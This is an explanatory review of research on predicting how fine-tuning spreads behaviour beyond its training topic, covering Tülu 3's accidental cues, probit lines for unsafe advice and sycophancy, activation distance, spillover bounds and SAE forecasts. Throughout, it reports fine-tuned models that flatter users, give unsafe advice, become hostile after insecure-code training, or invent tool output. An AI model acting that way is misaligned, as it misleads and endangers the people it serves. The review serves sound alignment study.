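The crudest rule is that training changes nothing outside its topic. This is usually right, and a forecaster who always predicted no new failure would have been correct in 78% of the test cases in AlignmentForecastBench. But the rule's prediction is the same for every dataset, so it can't identify the exceptions. High confidence in it is also risky, because a broad change has a surprisal of 6.6 bits for someone who gave the rule a probability of 0.99, compared with 2.2 bits for someone who gave it 0.78.

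Another rule is that behavior changes most on the prompts most similar to the training examples. Turner and colleagues' medical model fits this rule, giving bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. But it is hard to decide what counts as similar. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes two sets of questions that are identical except for a formatting tag. Reinforcement learning on either set reduced performance on the other to zero. No ordinary measure of text similarity would have predicted this result, though the researchers built the case deliberately and natural failures may look different.

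The third rule is that a model learns whatever pattern separates one group of training examples from the rest. This rule would at least have led a forecaster to check the tag.

### Chunky post-training

Developers usually assemble post-training data from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. The prompts in a dataset often share accidental features, such as a format or a vocabulary, and a model can learn to treat these as cues for that behaviour. Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training. They studied its causes in Tülu 3, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published all 940,000 supervised training examples.

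| Pattern in the training data | What Tülu 3 does |
|---|---|
| About 250 questions ask when someone invented a thing they didn't invent, and the answers deny it | Denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod |
| The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset | Answers a question about language with code if the wording is formal |
| 220 prompts teach the model that Ai2 made it | Sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models |
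| In one maths dataset, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a typesetting notation, and 65% of answers use a Python algebra tool | Uses the tool more when a question contains LaTeX, although it can't run the tool and has to invent the output |

Only 0.07% of prompts in Tülu 3's other maths datasets contain LaTeX. It is about 330 times as common in the dataset used to teach the tool, which makes it a strong cue for using the tool. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary maths questions without changing their meaning, the model used the tool 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

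They also tested whether the patterns cause the behaviour by training models on different numbers of the invention questions. The models denied fewer true facts when there were fewer false-premise questions or when the data also included true-premise questions with correct answers. False denials also fell when they left out the rest of the dataset containing these questions, about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. A forecaster who looked only at the 250 questions would have missed the effect of those other prompts.

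This is good evidence that the rule explains the bad answers, but much weaker evidence that it could have predicted them, because Murray and colleagues worked backwards from the bad answers. They searched for prompts that produced such answers, then found the 1,000 descriptions of training answers that most closely matched each one's fault. To count which features the corresponding prompts shared, they sorted descriptions of the training prompts into 25,000 groups. Someone who started from the training prompts and paired each group with 100 possible behaviours would have 2.5 million candidate regularities, most of which the model presumably never learned.

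The rule also doesn't determine which of several regularities a model will learn. "Deny false premises" and "deny that anyone invented anything" fit the 250 invention questions equally well. Every model denied more than 90% of the false claims, so the denial rate didn't show how much each one had also learned the second pattern.

Later training makes prediction harder. Tülu 3 went through two further stages after supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened some of the accidental habits and weakened others. Murray and colleagues couldn't find a simple way to predict which. They also gave the model a prompt containing ten examples of the assistant correctly denying a false claim about an invention. The model then denied true facts less often than it did with no examples, possibly because it had learned the habit only for questions that open a conversation.

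Sometimes even the cue is unclear. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Can 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues tried dozens of wordings and saw no clear pattern. The cause may be another accidental regularity, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the training data.

A fairer test of the rule is to plant a regularity before training and see whether the model relies on it. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They tested maths, instruction-following and questions about documents, with misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the data. Models "often but not always" did worse when more of the data contained these patterns. The rule therefore describes a tendency and is most useful for suggesting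 tests. For example, a developer who finds a feature concentrated in one dataset can add it to unrelated prompts and see how the model's responses change.

### A straight line between two rates

A more precise rule predicts how much a behaviour spreads. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models from four families on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or on sycophantic answers about law or medicine. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, then measured how often each model showed the behaviour inside and outside the training topic.

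The two rates fall close to a straight line after a probit transform, which converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of that curve, then Φ⁻¹ turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. The rule is

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where p_in is the rate inside the training topic and p_out the rate outside it. Each pair of topics has its own intercept α and slope β, but different models and training settings share roughly the same line.

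For models trained on bad medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on the judge. Take 0.63, and suppose an earlier model gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 30% of DIY questions. Since Φ⁻¹(0.50) is 0, the intercept is Φ⁻¹(0.30), or −0.52. If a new model gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions, then

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ −0.52 + 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.28,

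and the forecast for DIY questions is Φ(0.28), or about 61%. With the lowest and highest slopes it would be 58% and 65%.

A real forecast requires the line to hold for models that weren't used to fit it. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models and predicted the fifth. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for those no better than the fifth model's own average. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, R² was negative, so the line did worse than that average, which a forecaster wouldn't know in advance. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours, so the forecast of 61% means roughly 50% to 70%.

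Sycophancy is easier to predict partly because its lines are close to p_out = p_in. A model that flatters users about law does so about as often when the subject is finance or sport, so a forecaster could do well by assuming the same rate everywhere.

Under this rule, developers who try to limit the spread by lowering the learning rate, training for less time or increasing weight decay mostly move the model along its line, so the behaviour spreads less only because the model has learned less of it. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports a similar finding for the loss of general abilities. As training on a narrow task proceeds, task error and broad performance follow a shared curve, and many methods of stabilizing training change how fast a model moves along the curve more than they change its shape.

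p_in comes from a model that has already been trained, so this is not yet a forecast from data alone. A developer could guess p_in before training, since models usually learn what they are trained to do. In the example above, a guess of 70% to 95% would put the DIY rate between 42% and 70%. The developer would also need earlier runs on the same pair of topics to fit the line, so the rule can't reveal a kind of spread that nobody has tested for.

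Mukherjee and colleagues' tests of unsafe advice and sycophancy also stay within advice-giving. Medicine and DIY are much closer to each other than bird names are to the telegraph. The rates also depend heavily on the judge. On the same 547,156 medical and DIY answers, their judge marked 25.4% as unsafe, while the scoring rule from the original insecure-code experiment marked 4.3% as misaligned. The straight line appeared with both, but a forecast made with one judge would be badly wrong if checked against the other.

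### Training only the later layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and developers can train some while leaving the others unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the choice of layers changes the slope of the line. For medical advice and DIY, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the later layers gave a lower slope in all ten pairs of topics for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

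A lower slope doesn't guarantee a lower rate, because the intercept can differ too. The comparison therefore used pairs of runs whose rates of unsafe answers within the training topic differed by at most two percentage points. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the later layers lowered the rate on other topics by a median of only 2 points, but many of those models had barely learned the behaviour, so little could spread. Where both models gave unsafe answers to at least half the questions on the training topic, the median reduction was 28 points, and training the later layers produced the lower rate in 94% of comparisons.

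Nobody has a good explanation for why training the last layers gives a narrower effect. If those layers had no access to the features that produce broad misbehaviour, steering the model there should also give a narrower effect. But when Mukherjee and colleagues added a steering vector for unsafe advice at different depths, it worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. Training the later layers also made no clear difference to the spread of sycophancy. A forecaster should therefore ask which layers a developer plans to train, but can't assume the answer matters for every behaviour.

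### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues, who call emergent misalignment "expected generalization", make the rule about similar prompts precise by measuring similarity inside the model before fine-tuning. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the training prompts, record its internal activity at the last token of each prompt, and average these records.
2. Do the same for each test prompt and calculate its distance from that average, defined as one minus the cosine similarity.
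3. Fine-tune the model and have a judge rate the harmfulness of its answers to the test prompts from 0 to 100.
4. Sort the test prompts by distance, divide them into groups of up to 20, and compare each group's average distance with its average harmfulness.

The experiment used 822 real chatbot prompts, selected because a model told to be evil could give harmful answers to them. Harmfulness fell as distance rose, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the models showed a correlation of only −0.07, so the pattern isn't just due to some prompts always getting worse answers.

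The grouping makes the relationship look stronger than it is for a single prompt, because averaging removes noise. If r is the correlation for single prompts and the noise in different prompts is independent, the correlation for averages of 20 is about

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/20).

A correlation of only −0.23 between distance and harmfulness across single prompts would be enough to produce a correlation of −0.73 across groups. Distance would then explain about 5% of the variation in harmfulness from prompt to prompt. It would be useful for comparing broad kinds of prompt, but not for predicting how the model will answer a particular one.

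A forecaster would also have to choose the layer and the measure of distance before training, whereas Li and colleagues picked the layer afterwards. For Gemma trained on insecure code, replacing cosine similarity with straight-line distance reversed the sign of the correlation. The lengths of that model's activity vectors varied so much between prompts that straight-line distance mostly measured length.

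Some of the effect may come from how much freedom a prompt allows. A request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, the prompts closest to the training data were also the most open-ended. Li and colleagues found no such pattern for insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain the whole effect.

The rule failed on small changes in wording. With a few random tokens added to the end of the eight usual questions, average harmfulness could differ by 50 points or more between versions of the same question. In the three models tested, the correlation between distance and these differences was between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction in the original model's activity predicted harmfulness much better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. But it was fitted to scores from the fine-tuned model, so it can't replace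 a forecast made before training.

Li and colleagues' main distance measure can't predict whether training will make a model harmful, because it uses only the training prompts and not the answers. Replacing the bad medical answers with good ones would leave every test prompt's distance unchanged, but training on the new dataset shouldn't make the model harmful. Once a developer knows that a dataset causes misalignment, distance helps rank the prompts that need testing.

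### The dispute with the persona explanation

Li and colleagues reason that a model with a generally evil persona should misbehave whether or not a prompt resembles the training data. For each model, the table compares their results from insecure-code training with those from prompting the original model to be evil. The figures are correlations between distance and harmfulness for a wider set of 2,000 prompts.

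| Model | Trained on insecure code | Instructed to be evil | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Only training produced a clear negative correlation in all four models. There is also evidence that misalignment directions differ between datasets and that format matters. Together, these findings count against the idea that a single evil character appears equally in every conversation.

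This doesn't rule out a persona that appears more readily in some contexts than in others. An instruction to be evil is present in every conversation, whereas fine-tuning may link the bad character to prompts like those in the training data. A model could then behave as a mixture of characters, with the bad one more likely on similar prompts. The instructed models are also a poor standard for what a persona looks like, because their correlations range from −0.66 to +0.69.

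Distance from the training data helps to predict which prompts will get harmful answers, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on flawed code should be hostile to humans instead of merely careless. The persona account addresses the kind of behaviour but gives no measure of how it should fade as prompts become less similar to the training data. Researchers could test whether the persona account adds anything by choosing prompts at the same distance from the training data, including some that a malicious character would answer differently from a careless one. If the trained model's answers to those prompts match the malicious character's, distance alone isn't enough to predict the model's behaviour.

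### Why some spillover is unavoidable

*Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, gives another reason to doubt that training can change a model's answers on only one topic. The paper uses "spillover" to mean any change in a model's outputs on inputs outside the fine-tuning set, and proves a lower bound on it under certain conditions. The proof uses the same first-order approximation as the theorem on subliminal learning.

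Consider a model with a single output, and let J(x) be the vector that describes how its output on input x responds to each weight. Gradient descent on a few examples moves the weights by some Δ that is a combination of the vectors J for those examples. Awasthi and colleagues define the overlap γ by

γ² = the smallest value of E[(J(x) · v)²],

where E is an average over the other inputs, and v can be any direction of length 1 that the training examples can push the weights in. If γ is above zero, every such direction also affects the other inputs.

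Let r be the list of changes that training has to make to the outputs on its own examples, and σ the largest factor by which those outputs can respond to a weight change of length 1. Fitting the examples then requires a weight change of length at least ‖r‖/σ. In a linear model, the spillover is therefore

½ E[(J(x) · Δ)²] ≥ ½ γ²‖Δ‖² ≥ ½ (γ‖r‖/σ)².

A bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, provably holds for nonlinear models if the weights move only a little and J changes smoothly.

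Suppose a model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training has to raise its output on the input (1, 1) by 2. Gradient descent adds 1 to each weight. This doesn't change the output on (1, −1), but it raises the output on (10, 10) by 20, although (10, 10) is much further from the training example. Awasthi and colleagues found the same effect in small networks, where spillover (the change in outputs on other inputs) sometimes grew with distance from the training example. Penalizing changes to the weights made those changes smaller but didn't eliminate the spillover.

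These results don't contradict Li and colleagues, who measured distance by the angle between internal representations rather than between raw inputs. But the results show that distance predicts generalization only if it tracks how strongly two prompts depend on the same weight changes.

The theorem is hard to use as a forecast for a real language model. It assumes a squared-error objective, and Awasthi and colleagues tested it only on linear models and small networks. Because γ depends on the least affected direction, the bound also tends to weaken as the number of training examples grows. The theorem also covers only how much the outputs change, not what the change means. For example, a model that started using longer sentences everywhere would have spillover without being misaligned.

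A small overlap doesn't guarantee safety either, since the theorem gives only a minimum. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on such a guarantee is dangerous. They show that even when fine-tuning moves the weights at right angles to the directions that matter for safety, this separation is unstable during gradient descent. The separation is commonly thought to keep safety intact during fine-tuning on harmless tasks. On their account, safety depends on a few directions along which the error surface curves sharply, and a first-order measurement can't detect the danger. A developer who found no overlap before training could still see the model lose safety later in the run.

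### Forecasts from a model's activations

Some methods predict the effect of training from the original model's internal activity on the dataset. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Betley and colleagues used to find the Israel-related features. They put two worked solutions from a maths dataset in the prompt and identify the 100 features whose activity changes most. They then measure how strongly those features respond to questions from other subjects. The stronger the response to a subject, the more the model's performance on it should change after training.

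In Qwen2.5-7B, 57 of the 100 features that changed most with examples in the prompt were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. The same comparison worked much less well on the model's raw activity, where a change in one skill is spread over many dimensions. For three models trained on 817 maths problems, the scores correlated above 0.7 with the actual changes in performance across the subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. That test has only 14 subjects, so a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.90.

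This method predicts where performance will change and roughly by how much, but it covers skills, not character. Its first step also assumes that examples in the prompt affect a model much as training on them would. That assumption fails for the reversal curse and for number sequences that carry a hidden preference, so the method would probably miss those effects.

Wang and colleagues try to forecast changes in a model's character by adding a dataset's average activity back into the untrained model. They forecast preferences for pandas and presidents, and how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after training on four datasets. Before this training, the model gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time.

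| Training data | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions, no safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Ordinary instructions, some safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The method correctly predicted a rise in all four cases, and it took about a fifth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning in the paper's tests on this model. But always predicting some loss of safety would also have given the right direction. The order matters more to a developer choosing between datasets, and the method ranked both instruction datasets as riskier than both code datasets when the reverse was true. Secure code also did more damage than insecure code, so much of the change the method had to predict was probably drift.
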